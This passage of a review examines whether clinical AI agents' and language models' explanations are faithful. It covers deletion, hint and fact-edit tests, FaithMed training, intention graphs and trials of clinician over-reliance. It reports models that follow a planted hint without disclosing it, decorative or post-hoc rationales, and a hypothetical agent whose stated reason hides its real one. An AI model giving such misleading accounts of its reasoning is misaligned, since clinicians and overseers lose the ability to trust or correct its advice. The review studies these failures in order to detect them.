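CBM-RAG, a radiology system in Collaco and colleagues' review, comes fairly close to this design because it separates the reasoning about disease from the writing of the report. Its concept bottleneck model (CBM) scores recognisable findings in an image and calculates the diagnosis from those scores. The findings can explain a diagnosis but not a course of treatment, because they aren't plans.

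Developers can also use a language model earlier in the process, to supply an explicit agent with beliefs or draft its plans. Suppose a model reads the GP's letter and enters "no active infection" in the gout agent's records. If the model misread the letter, the agent's explanation will be faithful to its records but wrong about the patient, and the only account of how the mistake arose may be another rationale. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) asks whether reliable explanations are always possible for agents with such components, but leaves the question open. For the gout agent, a sensible minimum would be to mark which beliefs came from the laboratory and which from a model's reading of a letter.

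### What clinical systems offer

Collaco and colleagues searched four databases in November 2025 for healthcare agents with some form of explanation. They found 1,102 records, read 72 papers in full and kept nine. Of the papers they rejected at the last stage, 27 described systems that weren't really agents and 17 had no explanations or an unclear method of producing them.

All nine systems gave explanations as text, usually step-by-step reasoning or the separate outputs of agents with different roles. Most also linked to evidence they had retrieved, such as guidelines or research papers. Five were proofs of concept, and researchers had tested the other four on benchmarks or existing data. None of the papers reported prospective clinical deployment, and some of the systems weren't meant for patient care. One predicts how drugs interact with their targets, for example, and another labels single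 cells.

The review classes most of the explanations as "intrinsic" because the systems produce them while working rather than afterwards. That doesn't necessarily make them faithful, since text that a model writes during its work can still have no influence on the result, and Collaco and colleagues didn't set out to test this. They call their findings early trends, which seems right for a review of nine papers. They may also have missed some systems, because one database returned more than 80,000 results and they had to narrow that search to titles and abstracts.

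### Testing a rationale

Researchers usually can't inspect the inside of a commercial language model in enough detail to see why it chose an answer. They can change something and run it again, though. Here is how the main tests would work on the gout case:

| Test | What the researcher changes | What to expect if the rationale is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a reason | Removes the eGFR from the case, or the sentence about it from the model's reasoning | If the rationale gave the eGFR as a decisive reason, the advice changes |
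| Plant a hint | Adds "The correct answer is naproxen" | The model sticks to colchicine, or it mentions the hint |
| Edit the facts | Changes the eGFR from 25 to 90 | The reasoning uses the new figure, whether or not the advice changes |
| Reword the case | Puts the same facts in different words | The advice and the main reasons stay the same |

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, applied the deletion and hint tests to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. They used 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For the deletion test, they blanked each step of a model's reasoning out of the question, one at a time, and asked again. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps. The method can't easily remove knowledge that the model supplies itself, such as the fact that NSAIDs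 can injure weak kidneys, because the question doesn't contain it.

They also report that deleting steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, even though average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. The first result compares the rate at which deletions corrected wrong answers with the rate at which they spoiled right ones. The models got only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong to begin with, so the rate of corrections is based on very few questions.

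The hint test gives clearer evidence. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line saying that a wrong option was correct, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Without hints, the models had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly, so the hint must have changed most of these answers. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of cases. A GP who wrote "probably an infected joint" in a referral might therefore get the same diagnosis back with medical reasons and no sign that the referral had influenced it.

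The hint was blunt, and a real referral would rarely be so definite. A subtler cue had almost no effect. When the researchers showed the models three worked examples whose correct answer was always option B, the models wrongly chose B in at most 2% of cases.

Researchers also disagree about how much it proves when a model doesn't mention a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) states one position in its title, but it cites a reply arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might lead a model to examine one option more closely, and the medical reasons it finds there might then change its answer. The rationale would omit the hint but still give real reasons for the answer.

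### Editing the facts of the case

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a much larger study in which they edited the facts in four sets of medical questions and collected about 364,000 responses from 14 models. Some edits changed the patient's age or sex, some turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", and some swapped words such as "mild" and "severe".

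Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide as the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When Xu and colleagues changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model gave the same answer and its reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could analyse, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. The new fact appeared in the reasoning only 10.5% of the time.

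Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer is not in itself a mistake. A rationale that doesn't mention an edit is also hard to interpret, because a doctor who thinks a patient's sex makes no difference to the treatment may reasonably leave it out. But a rationale that repeats "acute" after the question has changed to "chronic" is clearly wrong. The 72.9% figure includes both kinds of case.

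Xu and colleagues support their interpretation with two further tests. In the first, they altered the models' reasoning, for example by cutting it short or deleting a step, and had the models continue from the altered version. For 12 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points. In the second, they compared nine models' answers with and without step-by-step reasoning and found a median difference of only 0.4 points, in favour of answering directly.

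They call the reasoning "decorative" because it doesn't drive the final answer, and distinguish this from "unfaithful" reasoning, which would also misdescribe what did drive it. Their tests show only that the reasoning is decorative. A decorative rationale can still be useful, since a GP might spot an error in it. The 72.9% figure also comes from 11 small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, that are considerably weaker than the ones Afolabi and colleagues tested. The three commercial models in the study could be tested only on their answers.

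Asking a model for reasons can nevertheless change its answer, even if the particular reasons have little to do with that answer. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text, such as health records and online consultations, in nine languages. When asked to reason step by step, 82 of the models (86.3%) did worse. The losses were small for the best models, at 1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 for GPT-4o, and larger for weaker ones. A hospital that asks for a readable rationale may therefore get somewhat less accurate answers.

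### When several reasons point the same way

The deletion tests have a more basic problem. Suppose the gout patient also had a stomach ulcer, and either the ulcer or the low eGFR would be enough to rule out naproxen. If a researcher deletes only one of them, the other still rules out naproxen and the advice doesn't change. By this test, both reasons look irrelevant, although deleting them together might well bring naproxen back.

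Even a BDI agent with a perfect log could do badly on this test. The gout agent did rule out naproxen because of the low eGFR, but raising the eGFR to 35 might not change its advice, because it might prefer colchicine anyway.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) provide some evidence in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* that this matters in practice. They had six models answer 150 MedQA questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. Removals changed 21% of answers that were originally right and 40% of those that were wrong, and they changed answers more often on harder questions.

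Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models use shortcuts on easy questions and invent plausible reasons afterwards. But overlapping reasons would produce the same pattern. An easy exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one makes no difference, while a hard question may depend on a single test result.

Random variation could also contribute. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed the answer more often when a model was inconsistent in repeated runs. They regard this as a warning that consistent models may be less faithful. But an unstable answer is more likely to change regardless of what is deleted, even if nothing is.

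In the paper's worked example, a model diagnosed a newborn with DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition, and listed five concepts. Three of them changed the answer when removed. Two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions that aren't among the findings in the paper's summary of the case, so it isn't clear what removing them took away.

For the rewording test, which deletes nothing, Bolla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question three times. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, gave its original answer to 90% of the paraphrases, but OpenBioLLM did so for only 49%. In the newborn's case, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer to a different genetic condition after one rewording. A doctor would want to know about this instability, whatever the rationale contained. However, because a language model wrote the paraphrases, some may have altered the facts.

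So the 10% and 23% figures don't mean that 90% or 77% of the stated reasons were false. A fairer test would delete reasons in groups as well as one at a time, which for five reasons means up to 31 altered versions of each case. It would also repeat the question unchanged, to measure random variation, and delete case facts that the rationale leaves out. If deleting those facts changes the answer as often as deleting the stated reasons does, the rationale doesn't show which facts affected the answer.

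Even a thorough deletion test could be misleading with public exam questions, because a model that saw a question during training may remember the answer after every useful clue is gone. All these deletion and hint tests also used multiple-choice questions, whereas an agent looking after a patient decides what to look up, when to act and when to stop. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call faithfulness the weakest part of current evaluation. They identified only one clinical deletion study, although Xu and Bolla and their colleagues had by then reported theirs. They also point out that medical schools' methods for scoring students' reasoning assume that what someone writes is a meaningful account of how they thought, which is a risky assumption for a language model.

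### Training models to reason better

One response is to train models on their reasoning as well as their answers, which is the purpose of FaithMed. Zhang and colleagues worked with clinicians to write a checklist based on five stages of evidence-based medicine:

- **Ask:** put the problem as a clear clinical question.
- **Acquire:** find relevant evidence.
- **Appraise:** judge how relevant and supportive it is.
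- **Apply:** connect it to the patient.
- **Assess:** review the reasoning and the decision.

Fifteen yes-or-no criteria remain from a draft list of 26. During training, another language model marks each step against the criteria that apply to it, so a search counts towards "acquire" but not "assess". The training signal for a step is A + λB, where A reflects whether the final answer was right and B reflects how the step scored compared with other steps in a similar situation. λ is set to 0.05, which keeps most of the emphasis on correct answers.

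Zhang and colleagues trained two small models from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on seven sets of medical questions. These are the average accuracies:

| | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Search, no extra training | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Search, trained on correct answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| FaithMed | 47.8% | 61.2% |

The checklist scores improved too. For the larger model, the score for applying evidence to the patient rose from 23% to 41%, and the score for reviewing the decision from 9% to 19%. The gains in accuracy make it unlikely that the model had only learned to sound better. They also suggest that rewarding good reasoning doesn't have to reduce accuracy, whereas Wu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they simply asked for good reasoning.

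But Zhang and colleagues use "faithful" to mean that the reasoning sticks to the evidence, as judged by another model. Reasoning can meet that standard without influencing the answer. Using one kind of checklist for both training and evaluation is also risky, because the model may learn to write whatever scores well. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about MedR-Bench, which compares a model's reasoning with published case reports. The test can show that the reasoning resembles a good doctor's, but not that it led to the answer.

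FaithMed's searches would make a direct test fairly easy. A researcher could replace a retrieved passage with one that supports the opposite conclusion and see whether the answer changes to match. If the gout model cites a guideline against NSAIDs and still rejects naproxen after the researcher reverses the guideline, it probably wasn't relying on the guideline. It might have relied on sound medical knowledge from its training, in which case the advice would be good even though the citation was misleading.

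### Inferring goals from behaviour

The intentional policy graphs mentioned earlier test the goals people suggest for an agent against its actions, without using what it writes. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues introduced the calculation for this test in *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025).

Someone first divides the agent's world into a manageable number of situations. A program then counts how often each one occurs, what the agent does in it and what happens next. A suggested goal consists of a set of situations and the actions that would fulfil the goal in them. The strength of the agent's intention to fulfil goal d from situation s is

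I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(A_d | e_p)

Here p is a path from s to a situation in which the agent could fulfil the goal, and P(p) is the probability of following that path. The last situation on the path is e_p, and P(A_d | e_p) is the probability that the agent takes one of the fulfilling actions there. The sum covers every such path that does not fulfil the goal earlier. In this method, an "intention" is therefore a probability that an observer calculates rather than a commitment stored in the agent.

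Suppose a hospital buys a gout agent whose workings are secret, and an auditor suggests that one of its goals is to book a kidney test for patients on colchicine. The auditor's invented data might look like this:

| Situation | Share of observations | What the agent does | Strength of intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flare confirmed, no drug yet | 50% | Prescribes colchicine 80% of the time, otherwise prednisolone | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
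| Patient on colchicine | 40% | Books a kidney test 90% of the time | 0.90 |
| Patient on prednisolone | 10% | Closes the case | 0 |

The auditor then sets a threshold, C, below which the probability is too low to call an intention. Two measures show how well the suggested goal fits:

Coverage = Σ P(s)

Reliability = Σ P(s) × I_d(s) / coverage

Both sums include only the situations in which I_d(s) is at least the threshold C, and P(s) is the share of observations in situation s. Coverage is how often the goal offers an explanation, and reliability is how often the agent then fulfils that goal. With a threshold of 0.5, the first two situations count, so coverage is 90% and reliability is 80%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves only the patients on colchicine, which increases reliability to 90% but reduces coverage to 40%. An auditor who wants fewer false explanations has to accept more unexplained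 behaviour.

In their later paper, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues applied the method to 830 recorded scenes of people driving in Boston and Singapore. They suggested goals such as keeping in lane, turning left and slowing down for pedestrians. With a threshold of 0.5, they could attribute at least one goal to the drivers 76% of the time, and the drivers fulfilled it in 92% of those cases. Keeping in lane accounted for much of this result, since most scenes showed ordinary driving.

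### How far an inferred goal explains an action

High scores are good evidence that the graph can predict what the agent will do, but much weaker evidence of why the agent does it. For example, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also suggested some unsafe goals, and the one they attributed to drivers most often was ignoring a stop sign. The drivers were probably in a hurry or hadn't noticed the sign, but the calculation doesn't distinguish between an aim and a habit.

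The gout data show how this can produce a bad explanation. The method checks whether an action made a suggested goal more likely, and prescribing colchicine raised the chance of a kidney test from 0.72 to 0.90. If the GP asked why the agent prescribed colchicine, the answer would be "to book a kidney test", which gets the relationship backwards. If the auditor added "end the flare" to the list, the GP might also get a sensible reason, but would still get the silly one.

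An intention can also score highly because the goal is easy to reach. Gout flares usually settle on their own within a couple of weeks, so an agent that did nothing would still have a high probability of reaching the end of the flare. Montese points out that the formula mixes how much the agent is working towards a goal with how feasible the goal is, and proposes also calculating the highest probability the agent could reach if it always chose the best action for that goal. An agent whose probability is well below that maximum probably isn't pursuing the goal very hard. This work is still in progress.

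Missing information can also lead to wrong inferences about intentions. The driving data didn't include the colour of traffic lights, so drivers who went through a green light look as if they had intended to slow down and then changed their minds. An auditor who couldn't see patients' preferences might similarly conclude that the gout agent was inconsistent, when it was giving prednisolone to people who had asked for it. Rare patients are a particular problem because the graph has the least data about them, and they are the patients for whom the GP is most likely to want an explanation.

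Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge these risks in their 2025 paper, warning that attributing intent to an opaque agent can be dangerous, partly because the agent may have no explicit intentions. They justify the practice as useful, and it clearly can be. A hospital could define an unwanted goal, such as prescribing an NSAID to someone with an eGFR below 30, and measure how often the agent heads towards it without having to decide whether the agent intends to. It could also compare the graph with the agent's rationales. If a language model regularly writes that it is protecting the kidneys but books a kidney test for only one patient in ten, someone should investigate the discrepancy.

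The method is least helpful for explaining why the agent didn't do something else, which is the question a GP is most likely to ask. If the agent has never prescribed naproxen in a given situation, the graph contains no information about what would have followed, so the method can't compare naproxen with colchicine. Answering would require an experiment. An auditor with access to a test version could make colchicine unavailable and see what the agent does. If it switched to prednisolone, that would be better evidence that it was trying to end the flare than another thousand colchicine prescriptions.

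## How a goal-based justification can mislead

An agent with explicit goals and an accurate log can still give the GP an explanation that sounds right and supports bad advice. Here are four ways this could happen with the gout patient:

| What goes wrong | What the GP reads | What the GP doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| A belief is false | "The eGFR is 25, so naproxen is out and I've reduced the colchicine." | The sample dates from an acute illness eight months ago, and the kidneys have since recovered. |
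| A goal is a poor stand-in for the patient's good | "The gout is under control, so I recommend no treatment." | The agent counts gout as controlled when urate is below 360 micromoles per litre. |
| A goal is left out | "I have no plan for injecting the joint." | A manager removed that plan to save money on specialist appointments. |
| The stated reason didn't drive the choice | "I preferred colchicine to prednisolone because of the diabetes." | The agent repeated whatever the patient took last time. |

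### Sound reasoning from an old test result

The outdated eGFR is hard to notice because the agent reasons from it correctly. If the figure were still 25, the agent would be right to rule out naproxen and reduce the colchicine dose, so a GP who checks the logic will find nothing wrong. The patient may then get too low a dose.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested a similar risk in *Fool Me Once?*. They showed 85 doctors and medical students chest X-rays with a finding suggested by an AI, and had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can describe a shadow on the lung accurately and still attribute it to the wrong disease. When the suggestion was wrong but the written explanation was mostly correct, participants agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points more often than when they saw no explanation.

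A false belief can also distort how doctors interpret later evidence. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses, then judged the drug to be more effective in them. It made no difference how reliable they thought the AI was. Similarly, if the flare settles on the reduced dose, as it might have done anyway, the GP could take that as confirmation that the agent was right about the kidneys.

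### Bad goals and missing goals

Keeping urate low is a sensible long-term aim in gout. But the level can fall during a flare, and a patient with a urate of 340 may be unable to walk. An agent whose only goal is a urate below 360 would have no reason to treat that patient's flare.

The GP would see the problem at once if the explanation were "The urate is 340 and my target is below 360," but the name "gout under control" hides it. An explanation program could therefore state the test for success along with the name of the goal. This works less well when the test is a proxy measure that usually matches the patient's interests, because the GP will have seen it lead to good advice many times.

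A missing goal is harder to find. If the manager deleted the injection plan before the agent ran, the log does not record the decision, and the agent's statement "I have no plan for injecting the joint" is literally true. Pressure on hospital beds could have the same effect. If a developer adjusted an agent to shorten hospital stays, it might recommend sending a patient home on tablets and mention only that the swelling had gone down.

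Saving money is a legitimate goal. Health services have to ration specialist appointments, and the GP might well agree with the manager. But a GP who knew that an option was missing because of cost could still decide to refer this patient.

### A good reason for a different choice

The explanation about diabetes gives a medically sound reason but is unfaithful in the sense discussed earlier. Language models can produce such explanations on demand. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a neural network labelled photographs of skin, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, then wrote an explanation for whatever label the network had assigned.

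The network labelled one harmless but unusual mole as melanoma. GPT-4V looked for signs of melanoma only because of that label, and its explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma, so this sounds like a reason for the diagnosis, even though the diagnosis came first.

### Why the form persuades

De Graaf and Malle described how people expect machines to explain themselves in human terms. This expectation can also lead a GP to assume too much about an agent. A colleague who says "I want this flare gone" would probably be troubled if the patient got worse, but the same sentence from an agent means only that it has a stored goal.

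Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, analyse this risk in the step-by-step reasoning of language models. They argue that human-sounding reasoning makes a model look like something that could have judgement. People then defer to it if they also believe that its judgement is better than theirs, and computers' reputation for precision encourages that belief. They don't think that seeming human is enough by itself, since people wouldn't trust just any human to calculate a dose. They cite a study in paediatric care in which an explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

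Lack and colleagues also warn that people may infer broad competence from good performance on one task. A GP who reads a careful sentence about the kidneys might assume the agent had also checked for clarithromycin, as a colleague thinking about the kidneys probably would have. The agent makes that check only if someone wrote it into the colchicine plan.

This argument is conceptual, and the evidence for it is indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes people more likely to accept bad advice, but found no study that had tested this directly. Wrong advice can greatly reduce accuracy even without fluent prose. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3%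 to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Kayser and colleagues found a hint that the form of an explanation also matters. Their participants thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although the same model made the predictions for both. To test this directly for goal-driven explanations, researchers could give two groups of clinicians the same facts, with the goal phrased as "I want to end the flare" for one group and "Goal: end flare" for the other, and compare how often each group checked the eGFR.

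### Trials with right and wrong advice

Several experiments have given clinicians a mix of right and wrong AI advice and measured what they did with it. The written reasons came from text-generating models, not from an agent's plans, so the results apply to goal-driven explanations only by analogy. The mistakes were about diagnosis or medical facts, and no experiment gave the AI a bad goal or hid one.

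In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, each participant read 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. When it was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Across all cases, accuracy was about the same for the four versions. The participants had training in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists.

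Xu, Hu and colleagues tested lay people and doctors separately. The 623 lay people each judged whether 12 moles were melanoma, with an AI that was wrong about two of them. These are the changes in their accuracy:

| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
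| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Compared with the label alone, the written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. On these figures, they would raise average accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time. Average accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect over-reliance, because persuasive explanations can raise it when the AI is fairly accurate, even if they do serious harm in the cases the AI gets wrong.

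The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, with or without written reasons. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu's interpretation is that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. But the doctors' accuracy could not fall much, since their first diagnosis without AI was right only 11.5% of the time. The comparison with medical students is more convincing, because the students relied on the AI more than the doctors did on the same task.

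Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for written reasons in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a brief answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief answer.

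Part of this gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it answered briefly. The step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect on cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, although that comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help mattered most. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

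The study also measured how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4:

| | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list (first answer) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

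Specialists were no more likely to follow wrong advice when it came with step-by-step reasoning than when it came as a brief answer. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases with step-by-step reasoning and five with brief answers, so one or two unusual cases could have changed the result.

Citations can be persuasive too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers but also abandoning 23 right ones.

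The physicians sometimes relied on the model too little and sometimes too much. They kept a wrong answer about 36% of the time when the model was right, and gave up a right answer about 35% of the time when the model was wrong. When the model was wrong, physicians who saw no support for its answer in the sources kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought a source supported it. The researchers didn't assign the support at random, so some physicians may have seen support because they already found the model's answer plausible.

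A gout agent's justification could easily mislead if it cited KDIGO's advice against NSAIDs in chronic kidney disease for a patient whose kidneys had recovered. The citation would be accurate, but the advice wouldn't apply to that patient.

Together, the trials suggest that written reasons are most dangerous for people who know least about the task. A recent chest imaging study similarly found that readers' expertise protected them from incorrect suggestions more than their confidence did, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. But expertise in reading an image helps because readers can check the image, whereas a GP can't tell from knowing about gout that an eGFR is eight months old.

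### Are stated reasons easier to dispute?

Supporters of goal-driven explanation can argue that it gives the GP something to dispute. The GP can look up when the laboratory took a sample or object to a target for urate, but a score of +27 for eGFR gives them nothing similar to check or reject. This helps when the explanation includes the faulty belief or goal, but not when it omits a goal or gives a reason that played no part in the choice. A tidy explanation might even discourage the GP from looking for such problems.

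People also dispute written reasons less than this argument requires. Kayser and colleagues' participants responded less to errors in the text than to errors in the heatmaps. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, whether the explanation was correct had little effect on whether radiologists accepted the diagnosis. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations increased how often people followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%, but didn't help them reject incorrect advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a model's reasoning after its answer did not reduce the harm from biased answers.

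One result from Xu, Hu and colleagues' experiment is encouraging. Primary care doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with written reasons (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). They may have read the text critically even when it didn't improve their diagnoses. A date is also easier to check than a description of a skin lesion, so a goal-driven explanation that includes the date might do better than these experiments suggest.

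Lack and colleagues would go further and discourage people from asking language models for reasons. That seems too strong for an agent whose explanation comes from its own log, because without the explanation the GP would have no way to notice the old eGFR. But they also point out that people may still accept a wrong answer when its explanation is faithful, and this applies to any agent.

### Changing how the advice appears

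According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), most remedies for over-reliance try either to help people understand how reliable the system is or to make them weigh the evidence themselves. One way to do the latter is to ask for the clinician's judgement before showing the AI's. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news report on the dermatology study, describes a suggested design in which the user commits to a diagnosis before the AI points out other conditions to consider. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a related system in which the clinician and the AI assess the case independently and the AI then writes a synthesis.

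Xu, Hu and colleagues directly tested whether it matters if doctors see the AI's suggestion first. Once all the doctors had seen the same information, the order did not affect their final accuracy. But seeing the AI first increased the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right. Of all the explanation types, written reasons had the largest increase, at 19 points. This is a crude measure of deference, since each doctor saw only two or three wrong suggestions.

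Physicians who commit to an answer first can still be misled. Those in Chanda and colleagues' study did so, and still gave up right answers when a source seemed to support the model. Committing first may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. In the gout case, a GP who first chose naproxen would see that the agent's recommendation differed, and might open the laboratory record to settle it. But a GP who had relied on the same old eGFR result as the agent would make the same error and see no disagreement.

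The agent could also present the case against its own advice. For colchicine, it might add, "No trial shows that this works better than a steroid for a patient like yours. The eGFR is eight months old, and if it is now above 30, naproxen becomes available." An agent with a goal-plan tree can produce the second sentence by looking for conditions that would change its options. The nearest evidence is Kayser and colleagues' finding that adding a heatmap to the text reduced over-reliance, perhaps because people could check the text against it. This is only weak support, because a heatmap isn't a counterargument.

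*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting reasons only when a user's trust is low, because earlier studies found that these reasons cause over-reliance. A GP who is about to reject good advice benefits more from the reasons than one who has already accepted it. But a clinical agent that withheld reasons from trusting GPs would also withhold details, such as a date, that might have changed their minds, so it should still show the facts it relied on.

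A more radical option is for the system to stop recommending one drug. Tim Miller proposed this approach, which he called "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The user chooses which hypotheses to explore, and the system provides evidence for and against each one. For the gout patient, the GP could ask about naproxen, colchicine and prednisolone in turn and then decide. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared a version of evaluative AI with ordinary recommendations in two experiments. The evaluative version improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance, but it made people slightly more likely to ignore good evidence from the AI.

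Listing alternatives alone can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses followed GPT-4's wrong first choice far more often than those who saw a brief answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so people stop thinking of other possibilities. Their lists gave reasons in favour of each diagnosis, whereas Miller's design also gives the evidence against. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes that design as showing the evidence only on request, and a busy GP may not request it.

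The gout agent's list would still lack the injection the manager removed, and the old eGFR would still count against naproxen. A blank row for "another treatment" would at least remind the GP that the list might be incomplete.

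## Checking a justification, and what the law requires

A GP who reads a single explanation can't easily tell whether a goal is missing or whether the stated reason played any part in the choice. A hospital or developer has a better chance, because its staff can open the log, compare many patients and run the agent on altered records. Four checks are worth running:

| Check | What it can reveal | Agent with explicit plans | Language-model agent |
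|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each belief to a dated source | Old, misfiled or invented data | Works | Works in part, because the tool log shows what the model received but not what it used |
| Compare the stated plan with the action log | Steps the agent described but didn't take | Works | Works for any action that goes through a logged tool |
| Change one belief or goal and run the case again | Stated reasons that didn't drive the decision | Works for both | Works for facts about the patient, but only for goals in the model's written instructions |
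| Have clinicians review the goals | Goals that are missing or badly defined | Works | Covers the written instructions, but training may have given the model other tendencies |

To trace a belief such as "the eGFR is 25", a tester opens the laboratory record and checks the patient, the figure and the sample date. The hospital needs a rule for how old a result may be, because the agent's reasoning will look just as sound when the result is out of date. Some beliefs, such as "the patient isn't already taking colchicine", may have no source, so testers should list them separately.

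Comparing the plan with the log is the easiest check to automate. The gout agent's plan includes blood tests in about a month, so a tester could take its last 100 colchicine recommendations and count how many led to a booked test.

Reviewing the goals takes more judgement. Clinicians should see each goal's rank, the name of whoever set it, and how the agent measures success, such as a urate below 360. Reviewers can't find a missing goal just by reading the list, so they could first write down the goals and treatments they would expect, then compare. A rheumatologist would probably write down a steroid injection and notice that the agent has no plan for one.

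### Raising the eGFR to 45

The agent told the GP that the low eGFR ruled out naproxen and that it preferred colchicine to prednisolone. To test the first claim, a tester copies the record into a test version of the agent, changes the eGFR from 25 to 45 and leaves everything else alone. In the goal-plan tree used earlier, naproxen becomes available at 30, so it should now be an option. The agent doesn't have to choose it, though, so more than one result is consistent with the explanation:

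| What the agent does at 45 | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|
| Recommends naproxen | This fits the explanation. |
| Recommends colchicine and reports that it prefers colchicine to naproxen | This also fits, but the tester should confirm that naproxen really was available. |
| Recommends colchicine and still reports that the eGFR rules out naproxen | The explanation is wrong. |
| Recommends prednisolone | Kidney function affects the choice in a way the explanation left out. |

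In the second case, the tester can block the colchicine and prednisolone plans and rerun both versions of the patient. At 45 the agent should fall back on naproxen, and at 25 it should report that it has no plan left.

An explanation can be faithful even when the recommendation is worrying. If the agent recommends naproxen to a patient with an eGFR of 45, the explanation has passed, but Abhishek and Cipolletta's table marks NSAIDs "avoid" for anyone with an eGFR below 60. The clinicians should then raise the cut-off.

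The tester learns little about the dose from the same run. An agent that follows Medsafe's advice should probably keep the reduced dose at 45, so the tester would also have to try a figure such as 70. In general, it makes sense to test values just above and below every cut-off in the tree.

With a language model, random variation and overlapping reasons complicate the result, as in the deletion tests described earlier. The tester should therefore run every version many times, including the unchanged one. Even then, a change in the advice would show that the eGFR mattered, but not that it mattered for the stated reason.

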